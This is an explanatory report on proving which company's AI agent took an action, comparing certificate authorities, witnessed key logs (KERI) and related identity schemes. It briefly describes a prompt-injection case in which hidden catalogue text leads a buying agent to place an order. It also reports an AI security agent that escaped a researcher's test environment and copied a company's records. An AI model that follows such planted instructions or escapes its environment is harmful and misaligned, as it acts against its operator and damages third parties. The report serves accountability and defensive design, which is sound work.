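# Witnessed Key Logs, Blockchains and Certificate Authorities for Attributing AI Agent Actions

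## What it takes to attribute an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in outside systems on behalf of a person or organization, called its operator. Companies now let agents place orders, send payments and change records without anyone approving each step. Attribution means showing afterwards, to someone who was not there, whose agent took an action. It is usually needed in a dispute, such as when a supplier wants payment for an order that the customer denies placing. A related need is withdrawal, which means getting everyone who trusted an agent to stop trusting it once its operator learns that the agent has gone wrong or is being impersonated.

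Certificate authorities, witnessed key logs and blockchains can each supply part of the evidence for attributing an agent's action. They prove facts about cryptographic keys, but linking a key to a company that a court can order to pay takes further steps.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and logs

A key pair consists of two large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Software uses the private key and a message *m* to compute a short string called a digital signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If one character of the message changes, the answer is no. With current algorithms and key lengths, nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, or to make a valid signature without the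 private key.

A supplier that has only the customer's public key can therefore check orders but cannot forge them. A password doesn't give this protection, because both sides handle it and either could have made up the message.

A valid signature shows that someone who could use the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who signed them or when. The date on an order is part of the message, so the signer can enter any date.

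A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256-bit fingerprints. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and finding two inputs that share one would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make. So a company can publish *H*(*x*) today, keep *x* to itself, and reveal *x* later to prove that it had already chosen *x*.

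Hashes can also link the entries in a log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so that *hₙ* = *H*(*eₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*), where *eₙ* is the content of entry *n*. If someone alters entry 3 in a log of 100, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 4, so the forger has to rewrite all 97 later entries. Anyone who kept a copy of the original *h₁₀₀* will notice the change. But the log's author can still prepare two complete versions, each internally consistent, and show one to a supplier and the other to an auditor. This is called equivocation, and a reader cannot detect it from one copy alone. Two readers have to compare copies, or a third party has to countersign one version and refuse the other.

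### From an order to a company

Suppose Company A runs a buying agent that signs its orders to supplier B, and B wants to hold A to one of them. B has to connect the order to a key, the key to a particular running copy of the agent, that copy to known software, the software to A as its operator, and A to a legal person. The chain has to end at a legal person because an agent has no legal personhood of its own, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and products for identifying agents. Any one of these links can fail even if the others hold.

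Often there is no signature linking the order to a key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6 percent of organizations run their agents on shared API keys. Despite its name, an API key works like a password: the software sends a secret string with each request. B's server sees the string too, so A can claim that B invented the request, and an outsider cannot tell who is right. Even a real signature can fall short if it covers the agent's login but not the order.

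The connection between a key and one running copy of the agent is weak because a private key is data and can be copied. A thief can copy it without removing the original, and A's own engineers can load it onto a thousand machines, after which a signature could have come from any of them. Chips that sign without releasing the key help a good deal, although a thief who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign.

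Next, B would like to know what that copy was running. One tool for this is SPIRE, which issues short-lived credentials to running software after checking such things as the user account of the process and the hash of the package it started from. Otsuka and colleagues object that all such checks authenticate the container but not its content, meaning the model's weights, the standing instructions in its system prompt and the purpose behind its next step. An intruder may be able to rewrite the instructions without changing anything SPIRE checks.

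Hundreds of companies may run the same product, so identifying the software does not reveal who set it to work. In A2A, Google's protocol for agents that deal with each other across companies, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its name, address and skills. The operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator can put false information on it. As IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) describes, B also has to judge a grant of authority that began inside A's systems, and the two companies may have no earlier agreement that covers the interaction.

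That leaves the operator and the legal person. Technical records identify a domain or a customer account, but a court needs a registered company or a human being. The domain may have changed hands since the action, or the account may belong to a subsidiary that A has wound up. B's evidence would then pass every computer check, but B would have no one who could pay its claim.

### A piece of software and one running instance of it

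Standards have long blurred the difference between a piece of software and a running copy of it. Two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the problem in a joint session in San Francisco in November 2026. According to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), the discussion concerned client identifiers in OAuth, the standard by which one service gives other software limited access through a token. Flanagan writes that people had not always been precise about whether such an identifier names a piece of software or a particular instance of it.

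*OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a client instance as a concrete runtime of the client, such as a process, container, function call or session. A second draft, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), considers agent platforms, which register a single client identifier and then run many agents under it, one for each user session or task. The service at the other end receives only the platform's identifier, so every session "collapses into one identity".

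This would be a practical nuisance for Company A. If it runs forty copies of its buying agent under one identifier and one copy starts placing absurd orders, B cannot tell from the token which copy is at fault and can stop it only by shutting out all forty.

As a remedy, McGuinness proposes a separate identifier for each instance, which a party called the attester assigns and vouches for. The draft forbids deriving this identifier from the instance's key because "keys are binding material, not identity". An instance can therefore change its key halfway through a job and keep the same identifier in the audit record. The attester may not reassign an identifier that still matters for an audit.

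The attester is typically the agent platform's own control software. If A runs the platform, B's evidence about which instance acted comes from A, which gives B little assurance in a dispute between them.

Both texts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months, and neither is a standard. The US standards institute NIST raises similar questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper that gathers views for a demonstration project. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and whether it should be attached to hardware, software or an organization.

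### Authentication, authorization, attribution and liability

In authentication, B checks at the time of a request that the requester holds the key B associates with A's agent. Authorization concerns whether the requester may do what it is asking to do. Neither establishes the other. A service that knows which software sent a request still knows "remarkably little" about whether to grant it, as Flanagan puts it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning the name of the person who gave it, which helps protect that person's privacy.

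Attribution comes later than authentication and has a different audience. B may be satisfied when the order arrives but have no evidence to show an arbitrator six months later. For example, a shared API key is good enough for authentication but provides almost no evidence of who placed the order.

Attribution also needs records that connect an action to the approvals behind it. Ordinary logs tend to hold entries like "payment executed" without a clear connection of this kind, according to Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They want records that link what the user intended, what the user delegated, what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. In one of their examples, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with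 a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. All three agents may have authenticated correctly at each step, but without linked records the traveller cannot find out which of them to blame or whom to ask for a refund.

Law and contract determine liability, meaning who bears the loss. Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Two industry coalitions made a similar point in comments to NIST. According to Kotz's summary in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they ask for records that let organizations reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility, and that separate human intent from what the agent carried out. But a good record does not by itself determine who is liable. No jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026. A court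 could accept that an order came from A's agent and still put the loss on B, for instance because B shipped the goods to an address it had every reason to find odd.

### The disputed order

The order for 40,000 euros carries a valid signature from the key of A's buying agent. Three sequences of events could have produced it.

In case 1 a thief steals the agent's private key at 14:00 and signs the order at 14:20. A notices the theft at 15:10 and withdraws the key at 15:15, 55 minutes after the forged order reaches B. However carefully B checks at 14:20, it finds a valid signature from a key that has not been withdrawn. Distributing withdrawals faster would not have helped, because there was no withdrawal yet; it would help only against an order that arrived after 15:15. The thief can also sign another order at 16:00 and date it 13:50, before the theft, and the signature will still be valid.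 Someone other than the signer therefore has to establish when an order was created. B's own clock is not ideal for this, because B has a financial interest in the order.

In case 2 there was no theft. The agent signed the order at 14:20, and A then changed its mind, perhaps because it found a better price. At 15:10 A announces a theft, and at 15:15 it withdraws the key. The order, the signature and the withdrawal can be bit-for-bit identical to those in case 1. Only evidence from outside the signature can distinguish an honest victim from a liar, and A's own logs are weak evidence because A could have written them to suit its story. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out more generally that an agent's records of itself are useful but cannot alone provide non-repudiation, meaning proof that stops a signer from later denying what it signed. B would want records from its own servers, from secure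 hardware or from a log that A does not control. Even those may show only that the order came from A's usual machine, and a thief who had broken into that machine would leave the same trace.

In case 3 the key stays where it belongs, so protecting it better would not have helped. The agent reads a document, such as a product catalogue, in which someone has hidden instructions to place the order, and follows them. This is prompt injection. Attribution succeeds because every link from the order back to A holds, and A cannot deny that its agent placed the order. A can only argue that it never authorized such a purchase, or that whoever planted the text, possibly B, should pay. Enterprise Security Tech reports that security guidance from the US agency CISA and its partners describes the same kind of problem, in which compromised agents with too many permissions can approve payments and still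 look legitimate in the audit logs.

### Three systems and who might cheat them

A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that signs certificates, which are statements that a public key belongs to a named party such as Company A. B accepts the key because it trusts the CA. The CA can later declare the certificate invalid.

In KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), the controller of an identifier keeps a signed, hash-linked history of its keys. The controller also chooses servers, called witnesses, that countersign each entry. B checks the history and the witnesses' signatures, and can use servers of its own choosing, called watchers, to look for a conflicting version.

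A blockchain is a hash-linked ledger that many computers share, and an operator can record an agent's identifier and current public key in it. Computers called validators agree on which entries to add and in what order, and B relies on enough validators following the rules.

The outside thief of case 1 has the agent's current private key, or control of the machine that holds it, and wants to sign as A for as long as he can. He may also try to replace the key with one of his own and lock A out of its identifier. He cannot alter or delete copies of old records that other parties already hold.

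A dishonest operator, as in case 2, is harder to deal with. It legitimately owns all its keys, so nothing it signs is a forgery. It can show different histories to different people, report a theft that never happened, and choose which internal logs to keep. If it runs its own attester, it can also make false statements about which instance was running.

The parties whose word B relies on may also be dishonest. A dishonest certificate authority can issue a certificate in A's name for a key that A has never seen. Dishonest witnesses can countersign two versions of one history, and dishonest validators can hold back the entry that withdraws a stolen key. These parties may also collude with each other or with the operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest spreading records over several independent logs to guard against one bad log, but they concede that their architecture does not protect against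 collusion among the operators of all the roles, or against a service that refuses to record what happened at its end.

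## How certificate authorities vouch for an agent's key

A certificate from a certificate authority (CA) links an agent's public key to a name that supplier B already knows, such as company-a.example. Web browsers have relied on certificates since the 1990s, and several projects now apply the same method to AI agents.

### From a key pair to a checked certificate

Company A generates a key pair for its buying agent. A's software then writes a certificate signing request, a short file with the new public key and the name A wants on the certificate, and signs it with the new private key. The CA uses the signature to check that the applicant holds the private key, which the CA never sees.

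Next the CA checks whether A is entitled to the name. For a domain name it usually uses ACME, a protocol that automates the check so that no person has to review the request. The CA sends A a random value, and A publishes a matching value in a file on its web server or in its DNS records, which are the domain's entries in the internet's address directory. If the CA finds the matching value there, it concludes that A controls the domain.

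The CA then writes the certificate in a standard format called X.509. The main fields are the name, the public key, the CA's own name, a serial number and the certificate's start and expiry dates. The CA signs these fields, *c*, by computing *s* = Sign(CA's private key, *c*), and the certificate consists of *c* and *s*. Anyone can check it with Verify(CA's public key, *c*, *s*).

B now needs to know that the CA's public key is genuine, which is the original problem one level up. CAs handle this with a chain in which a root key, kept offline by the CA, signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs customers' certificates. No higher key certifies the root key, so B's software accepts it because it is on a list, called a trust store, that came with the operating system or that B's administrators set up.

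When the agent connects, B's software verifies each signature up to a root in its trust store. It also checks the certificate's dates and name and, if B has set this up, whether the CA has withdrawn the certificate. Since anyone can present a copy of a certificate, the agent must also sign fresh data to show that it holds the private key.

This last step usually happens in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. On an ordinary website only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client also presents one, which lets B identify A's agent when the agent connects.

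Mutual TLS authenticates the agent well, but it gives B poor evidence of what the agent ordered. The agent signs only the opening of the connection, and the two sides then protect their messages with secret keys they share. B could therefore invent an order and fit it into the recorded session, just as it could with a shared API key. Outsiders can verify an order only if the agent signs the order itself with its certified key and B keeps the signature and the whole certificate chain.

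### What a certificate establishes about a company

Public CAs sell certificates at three levels of validation.

| Level | What the CA checks | What B learns about a legal person |
|---|---|---|
| Domain validation (DV) | The applicant controls the domain | Nothing |
| Organization validation (OV) | Domain control, and that the named organization exists and made the request | A company name and location that the CA has looked up |
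| Extended validation (EV) | The same more strictly, plus the company's registration details and the applicant's authority to apply | One particular registered company, with its registration number |

DV certificates are the most common. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of where they fall short. A firm's payment agent has instructions to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid DV certificate for it. The payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier. OV and EV certificates would help, but Courtney and colleagues write that companies rarely use them for agents.

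An EV certificate would identify a company that B can sue. But the CA has only checked that the company asked for a certificate, so B would need other records to determine whether anyone at A allowed the agent to spend 40,000 euros.

### Public and private certificate authorities

The CAs in the trust stores of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla form the public web PKI (public key infrastructure). They have to pass audits and follow the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers. In return, almost any computer accepts their certificates. However, the rules are meant for websites and can hinder other uses. For example, they prohibit names written as web-style addresses with their own prefix, so no public CA can issue a certificate for an agent name that starts with "ans://".

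Any organization can also run a private CA by generating a root key and signing certificates with it. Systems accept these certificates if someone has installed the CA's root certificate on them. If Company A runs its own CA, it can put anything it likes in the name field, including a department, an agent's role or a software version.

This works well within A. B has more reason to hesitate, because installing A's root means letting A vouch for itself. Such a certificate can still be good evidence against A. If the purchasing contract between the two companies includes the hash of A's root certificate, A will struggle to deny a key that its own CA has certified. Claims that help A, such as a claim that its CA withdrew the certificate an hour before the order, are harder to trust because A controls the records that would show whether they are true.

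Companies that trade with each other regularly can share a private CA run by an outside party. They have to agree on who that party is and what it must check.

### Certificates for a single running instance

The most widespread use of private CAs for software is probably SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open standard for naming running programs. A name might be spiffe://company-a.example/purchasing/buyer. The credential is either an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token, a short signed text. SPIRE implements the standard.

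A's administrators first enter a rule for which processes may have the name above, for instance those that run under the account "buyer" and were started from a package with a certain hash. Every machine runs a SPIRE helper program, which proves to a central server which machine it is on, perhaps with a document signed by the cloud provider. When a new copy of the buying agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper. It doesn't need a password, because the helper checks with the operating system which process is calling and looks up its account and package. If these match the rule, the helper generates a key pair and the server signs a certificate, which lasts one hour by default. The helper renews the certificate before it expires.

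With this arrangement, nobody has to store a long-lived secret in the agent's files, where a thief might find it. Otsuka and colleagues note that it also lets thousands of copies of one agent get credentials without anyone enrolling each one, and they rate SPIFFE as the most mature option for authenticating agents. But under a rule like the one above, A's forty copies would all have the same name. Each copy has its own key, so B could tell them apart if it kept their certificates.

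SPIFFE was not designed to show who an agent is working for. Kalyanasundaram writes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that workload identity alone identifies the service more than the party it acts for, and would combine it with tokens that name both the agent and the user who delegated the task.

The IETF working group WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is extending the approach to software that works across several systems and organizations. In one of its designs, the agent carries an identity token containing its public key and signs a second token to prove it holds the private key. WIMSE has also received drafts specifically about agents. One of these, AIMS, covers an agent's whole life cycle, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that its security sections were unfinished.

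### Certificate Transparency

A CA might certify a stranger's key for company-a.example, by mistake or because someone has broken into its systems. Company A would have no obvious way of finding out. Certificate Transparency (CT) addresses this by letting anyone see the certificates that public CAs issue.

Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a nearly final version to several public logs run by companies such as Google and Cloudflare. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signature over the certificate's contents and the current time. The SCT is the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours. The CA normally puts the SCTs into the final certificate, and the major browsers reject public certificates without them. B's ordering server is not a browser, though, and common software libraries don't require SCTs unless a programmer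 adds the check.

An SCT shows that the log received the certificate by a certain time. The log's operator does not investigate who owns company-a.example, so the certificate may still be incorrect.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. With eight entries, the log's software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root hash. The operator regularly signs the root hash and the number of entries. To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: one for entry 6, one for entries 7 and 8, and one for entries 1 to 4. Anyone can combine these with entry 5 and check whether the result equals the signed root. A proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, so a proof for a billion entries needs at most 30, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains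 everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

Monitors are programs that download and search every new log entry. Company A can subscribe to one and get an alert when a certificate it never requested appears for its domain. It can then ask the CA to withdraw the certificate. Monitors don't prevent the CA from issuing the certificate, and the stranger can use it until someone reacts. They also depend on the log's operator showing everyone the same log, which is a collusion problem.

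CT covers only the public web PKI. The SPIFFE certificates of A's agents appear in no public log, so B cannot later look up which keys A had certified.

An SCT resembles a witness receipt in KERI, since in both cases a server other than the key's owner signs something about a key, though neither signature is evidence that the agent placed an order. The log's operator accepts two certificates that give company-a.example different keys, because a company may well have both. A witness, however, signs the first valid version of an entry in A's key history and refuses any conflicting version. Two SCTs for different keys are therefore a reason for A to investigate, whereas two fully signed and witnessed versions of one entry prove that A cheated or that someone stole its keys. Trust over IP's protocol specification, *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, presents this difference as an advantage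 over CT. An SCT does include a clock time, while a receipt refers only to an entry's position in the history. A also chooses its own witnesses, while the CA picks logs that browser makers have approved.

### Names and signatures for AI agents

On October 30, 2026, an intruder copied many records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a login-software company. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS did not find the owner, and investigators could match the evidence to their logs only after the researcher read the company's notice and came forward.

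Agent Name Service (ANS), which began at the domain registrar GoDaddy, is meant to give agents an identity that others can check. In the design of Courtney and colleagues, A's agent could be named ans://v1.0.0.buyer.company-a.example. A sends a registration authority its domain, a version number, at least one network address for the agent and a certificate request. The registration authority checks the domain through ACME and arranges two certificates, one from a public CA for the domain, as for a website, and one from a private CA for the full name, including the version. It then records the registration in its own transparency log, and A adds DNS records that point to the entry. When the agent calls B over mutual TLS, it presents the certificate from the private CA.

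B can choose how much to check. The lowest tier, Bronze, requires only ordinary certificate checks. For Silver, B's software also compares the fingerprint of the agent's public certificate with one in A's signed DNS records. For Gold, it also verifies the log entry.

Some descriptions of ANS claim more than the design provides. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that users could verify whether an agent's code remained "authentic and unchanged". But nobody inspects the code. A has to register a new version whenever it changes the software, and the log records which version A declared and when. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running program to future work. GoDaddy advertises "No more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does" on *Discover Verified AI Agents*, its registry's front page. Under the published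 design, an applicant needs to prove only that it controls a domain, so the attacker with the look-alike domain could register too.

An operator can close part of this gap by adding either of two optional identifiers: an OV or EV certificate, or its Legal Entity Identifier, an international company code that doesn't depend on the domain. ANS also offers some protection when a domain changes hands. The registration authority repeats the domain check at every renewal and new version, a monitoring service watches the domain's ownership records, and the registration authority must withdraw the old registration if control has changed.

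ANS is in operation but unfinished. GoDaddy runs a public registry in which its public CA signs the website-style certificates, unless the operator supplies one from elsewhere. ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation (2026) on November 10, with eleven supporting organizations. The project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the specifications as drafts under active development. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found only mock cryptography in the reference implementation, the sample code that other developers build on.

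A competing proposal, DNSid, comes from the domain company Identity Digital, which spun it out as a company named Known in September 2026. DNSid is narrower than ANS because the owner publishes just one signed record in DNS.

Web Bot Auth, by contrast, uses no certificate for the agent's key. An automated client signs its web requests, and its public key sits at a fixed location on a domain (Rijo, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026). In the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), each request includes the web address of a key directory. B's server fetches the directory over TLS and checks the request with the key it finds there. The CA has certified only the website that hosts the directory. A valid signature links the request to that web address, but Meunier and Major state that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". The draft also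 doesn't define revocation.

The required signature covers the name of B's website but not the body of the request, where the 40,000-euro order would normally be. Anyone who captures the signature could attach it to a different order until it expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. A can prevent this by having its agent also sign a hash of the body, but the draft does not require it, mainly because most automated requests have no body.

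B knows that company-a.example served the key because B fetched it over TLS, but B cannot use that connection to prove this to an arbitrator later. The draft recommends also signing the directory with the keys it contains, but such a signature shows only that the key's holder claimed the domain, which an impostor could also do. An X.509 certificate is better evidence because it carries the signature of an outside CA that checked the domain.

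Web Bot Auth does have users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first agents it classifies as signed. Citing findings by the security company DataDome, Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around October 12, 2026, without announcing it. Few of Muse's requests were signed at that point.

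All these schemes depend on operators who want others to recognize their agents. The agent that got into WorkOS could have left out its certificate.

### KERI's objections and a reply

Trust over IP raises two objections to CAs. The first is that a CA merely asserts the link between a name and a key. The CA signs the certificate with its own key, so B can verify that the CA made the statement but not that the statement is true. If an attacker gets past the CA's checks, B will see a valid signature on a false certificate. KERI instead computes the identifier from the controller's public keys, and anyone can repeat the computation to check the link.

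The second objection concerns key changes. If A gives its agent a new key in June and gets a new certificate, nothing in that certificate shows that the holder of the old key agreed to the change. Another CA could also certify yet another key for the same name. Trust over IP considers this "essentially the same as starting over".

Both objections describe X.509 accurately. The second does little harm when B only wants to know whether today's key belongs to company-a.example. It matters more if A denies that the key from March was ever its own, because B then has to rely on the CA's records and perhaps a CT entry. ANS links each version of an agent to the previous one, but the registration authority makes that link without a signature from the old key.

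The first objection is weaker than it looks, because KERI avoids the CA's assertion by giving up familiar names. A KERI identifier is typically a string of 44 random-looking characters. B can verify which keys control it, but someone still has to tell B that the string belongs to Company A. A CA provides this connection by linking a key to a domain that A's customers already use or, with an EV certificate, to an entry in a company register.

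CAs also make it possible to withdraw trust centrally. If a CA proves careless, B's administrators can remove its root from the trust store, and every certificate under that root stops working on B's systems. Browser makers do this for billions of people at once. In November 2024, for example, Google's Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from the CA Entrust, using the dates in the SCTs to tell new certificates from old ones. The drawback is that the CA's honest customers have to find another CA. KERI has no comparable list of approved authorities, so B has to judge identifiers one at a time or pay someone to do it.

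Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft addressed to WIMSE, distinguishes obtaining another organization's keys, a problem technology can solve completely, from establishing that the keys belong to the real organization. Reece argues that no mechanism, including KERI and CAs, can remove this second step at first contact. Reece adds that a hash-linked history of keys can preserve the link between the keys and the organization through later key changes, so B has to take the step only once. With ordinary certificates, B relies on a CA again each time A changes its key.

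## How a witnessed key log proves control of an identifier

In KERI, Company A can create an identifier for its buying agent without applying to anyone. A's software generates keys, writes the public keys into the first entry of a new key event log, and uses the hash of that entry as the identifier. Whenever A changes the keys, it adds an entry to the log. Supplier B can read the log and work out which keys controlled the identifier at each point in its history.

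### The first entry

The specification from Trust over IP works through an example with a controller named Ean. Ean's log starts with an inception event, which has these main fields:

| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| t | icp | Type of event, here inception |
| d | EPR7…vhmB | Hash of this event |
| i | EPR7…vhmB | The identifier |
| s | 0 | Position in the log |
| k and kt | Three public keys; threshold 2 | Current keys, two of which must sign |
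| n and nt | Three hashes; threshold 2 | Hashes of the next keys, two of which must sign the next key change |
| b and bt | Four witnesses; threshold 3 | Servers that countersign events, and how many of them must do so |
| c | DID | Options that Ean has switched on |
| a | Empty | Hashes of outside data to which Ean commits |

Ean can keep each of the three current keys on a different device. A thief then has to break into two devices to sign anything, and Ean can still sign after losing one.

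The identifier is a hash of an event that must itself contain the identifier. Ean's software therefore fills the fields d and i with # characters, hashes the event in that form and writes the result into both fields. B checks the identifier by putting the # characters back and repeating the calculation. The first of the identifier's 44 characters specifies the hash function (E stands for BLAKE3).

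Changing one character in the keys, the next-key hashes or the witness list would produce a different identifier, so an impostor cannot put his own keys into Ean's inception event and keep Ean's identifier. But he can create a new identifier in a fraction of a second and claim it belongs to Ean, and nothing in the new log would show that the claim is false.

### An interaction and a rotation

The second entry in Ean's log is an interaction event, which commits Ean to data outside the log without changing the keys. It contains the sequence number 1, the hash of the inception event and a "seal", which is a hash of the outside data. Two of Ean's current keys must sign it.

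The data could be a contract, which Ean can keep private and reveal later because readers of the log see only its hash. B can also tell from the seal's place in the log which keys were in force when Ean made the commitment, so the commitment remains valid after Ean retires those keys.

The third entry is a rotation event, in which Ean replaces all three keys. The old keys cannot sign any later entry. Field k now contains the three public keys whose hashes Ean published in the inception event, and field n contains the hashes of three new keys. Ean also drops one of the four witnesses and adds two, bringing the total to five, and raises the witness threshold from three to four.

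Ean signs the rotation event with the new keys. The signatures must meet both the threshold that the inception event set for the next keys and the threshold that the rotation event sets for the current keys. Here both require two of the same three keys, so two signatures are enough.

### Links backward and forward

Each event contains the hash of the one before it, which links the log backward. The next-key hashes link it forward by committing Ean in advance to the only keys that can sign the next rotation, a technique called pre-rotation.

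A thief who copies the current private keys from Ean's devices can sign interaction events in Ean's name, but he cannot rotate to keys of his own, because their hashes do not match the ones in the log. He also needs the next private keys to take over the identifier.

Ean can protect the next keys much better than the current ones. To sign something, a computer has to load the private key into its memory, where an intruder may be able to copy it. An agent that signs orders all day therefore exposes its current key the whole time. The next keys have signed nothing yet and can stay in a safe until the rotation. Even their public keys remain secret, because the log contains only hashes of them. A quantum computer that could derive private keys from public ones would therefore have no public key to start from.

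During a rotation, Ean's software creates and stores a new set of next keys before it reveals the old set. The log therefore always ends with a commitment to unrevealed keys. Each key starts as a next key, becomes a current key at one rotation and retires at the following one.

Pre-rotation stops a thief who has only the current keys from locking out the owner. Trust over IP presents it as the solution to the hard problem of changing keys securely, but the protection depends on where the owner keeps the next keys. A company that stores both sets on one server gains little.

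### Separating the signing keys from the rotation keys

The current and next keys can also belong to different parties. Suppose an outside platform runs A's buying agent and holds the current keys, while A holds the next keys. To move to another platform, A writes a rotation event with six current keys. Three are A's next keys, which it now has to reveal, and three are from the new platform.

KERI lets A give each key a weight, and signatures are sufficient if their keys' weights add up to at least 1. A gives its own keys a weight of 0 and the new platform's keys a weight of 1/2 each. Two of A's keys must sign the event because the previous entry committed to them. Two of the new platform's keys must also sign it so that their weights add up to 1. From then on, only the new platform can sign orders, and A has a new set of next keys in reserve. The old platform has no part in this procedure,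 so it cannot refuse to give up its authority.

### What a relying party checks

When B receives an order signed under A's identifier, B's software obtains the log and goes through it from the start:

1. It recomputes the hash of the inception event and compares it with the identifier.
2. For each later event, it checks that the sequence number is one higher than the last and that the event contains the previous event's hash.
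3. It verifies that enough of the keys in force at that point signed the event. For a rotation, it also hashes the newly revealed keys, looks for these hashes in the previous key-changing event and checks both thresholds.
4. It counts the valid witness signatures and compares the number with the witness threshold.
5. If the identifier is a delegated one, it looks for the delegator's approval in the delegator's log.
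6. It compares the log with any other copies it can find.

B can then check the signature on the order against the keys in the log. B can get the log from anyone, because a forger without the private keys could not produce one that passes verification.

An outdated copy is more dangerous. If the copy ends just before A's latest rotation, it passes the first five checks, and B may accept an order signed with a key A has already retired. B therefore needs a reliable source of recent copies.

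### Direct exchange, witnesses and watchers

In the simplest arrangement, A and B send each other their logs. Each keeps the other's log, checks new entries as they arrive and rejects any that conflict with the stored ones. Two companies that trade every week can manage without any other servers. But B will miss a rotation if A's message doesn't get through, and B can't tell whether A has sent the same log to its auditor.

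Witnesses help with both problems. A sends each new event to all the witnesses on its list. A witness checks the event and, if it is the first valid version for that position in the log, signs it, stores it and returns the signature to A as a receipt. A then sends the receipts to the witnesses so that each has the full set. For *N* witnesses this takes at most 2*N* exchanges, or ten for a pool of five. B can ask any witness for the log and verify the receipts using the witness list in the log, because each witness's identifier is its public key.

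The witnesses handle each identifier separately and do not need to agree on the order of events in different companies' logs. Trust over IP argues that this makes them faster and cheaper than a shared ledger.

However, A chooses the witnesses and may even run them all itself, in which case their receipts provide no evidence beyond A's own word. B can therefore use its own watchers, which collect the logs of many identifiers. B does not have to disclose which watchers it uses, so an attacker cannot easily find out which ones to deceive.

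Watchers follow the same rule as witnesses, which Trust over IP sums up as "first seen, always seen, never unseen". A watcher accepts the first valid version of an event and rejects any different version that arrives later. Suppose A's log has a rotation to key X at position 7, and B's watchers stored it in March. If someone steals the old keys in June and signs a different event for position 7, the watchers will reject it even if the signatures are valid. The rule has an exception for recovery, when a rotation can displace interaction events that a thief signed.

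Some watchers also keep the conflicting versions they reject, as evidence that someone stole A's keys or that A cheated. Trust over IP acknowledges that a watcher may be unable to tell which. Either way, B should stop trusting the identifier until A has resolved the conflict.

The rule also gives different results for people who receive the versions in different orders. If a forged event reaches B's watchers first, they will keep it and reject the real one. Trust over IP replies that a genuine event spreads to the watchers within seconds at most, which leaves a forger very little time. This is plausible if many watchers exist and share what they collect. But the specification describes a global network of watchers as something KERI will eventually bring about. Until then, B has to find out how many servers are watching A's log.

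### Delegated identifiers for a company with many agents

Ean's log also shows how one identifier can depend on another. A second controller, Fay, creates an identifier with a delegated inception event, which has an extra field containing Ean's identifier. Anyone could copy Ean's identifier into that field, so Ean has to approve the event by placing a seal with the event's hash in Ean's own log. The interaction event in the example contains this seal.

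Fay needs new approval from Ean for every key change. For example, the seal in Ean's rotation event approves Fay's first rotation. Fay can sign messages and interaction events alone, but B will not accept new keys for Fay without a matching seal in Ean's log.

Delegation suits Company A, which runs forty copies of its buying agent. A can create one main identifier, keep its keys in well-guarded hardware and give each copy a delegated identifier. A can approve all forty copies with a single event, because an event can contain many seals. Each copy then signs its own orders, so B can tell from the signature which copy placed an order, and A's main keys stay out of daily use.

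Delegation also protects the individual copies. A thief who steals both the current and the next keys of one copy cannot rotate to his own keys unless A approves the change. A thief who steals only A's main keys cannot do so either, because the copy's next keys have to sign the rotation. Delegation does not protect B against A itself, which probably holds all the keys.

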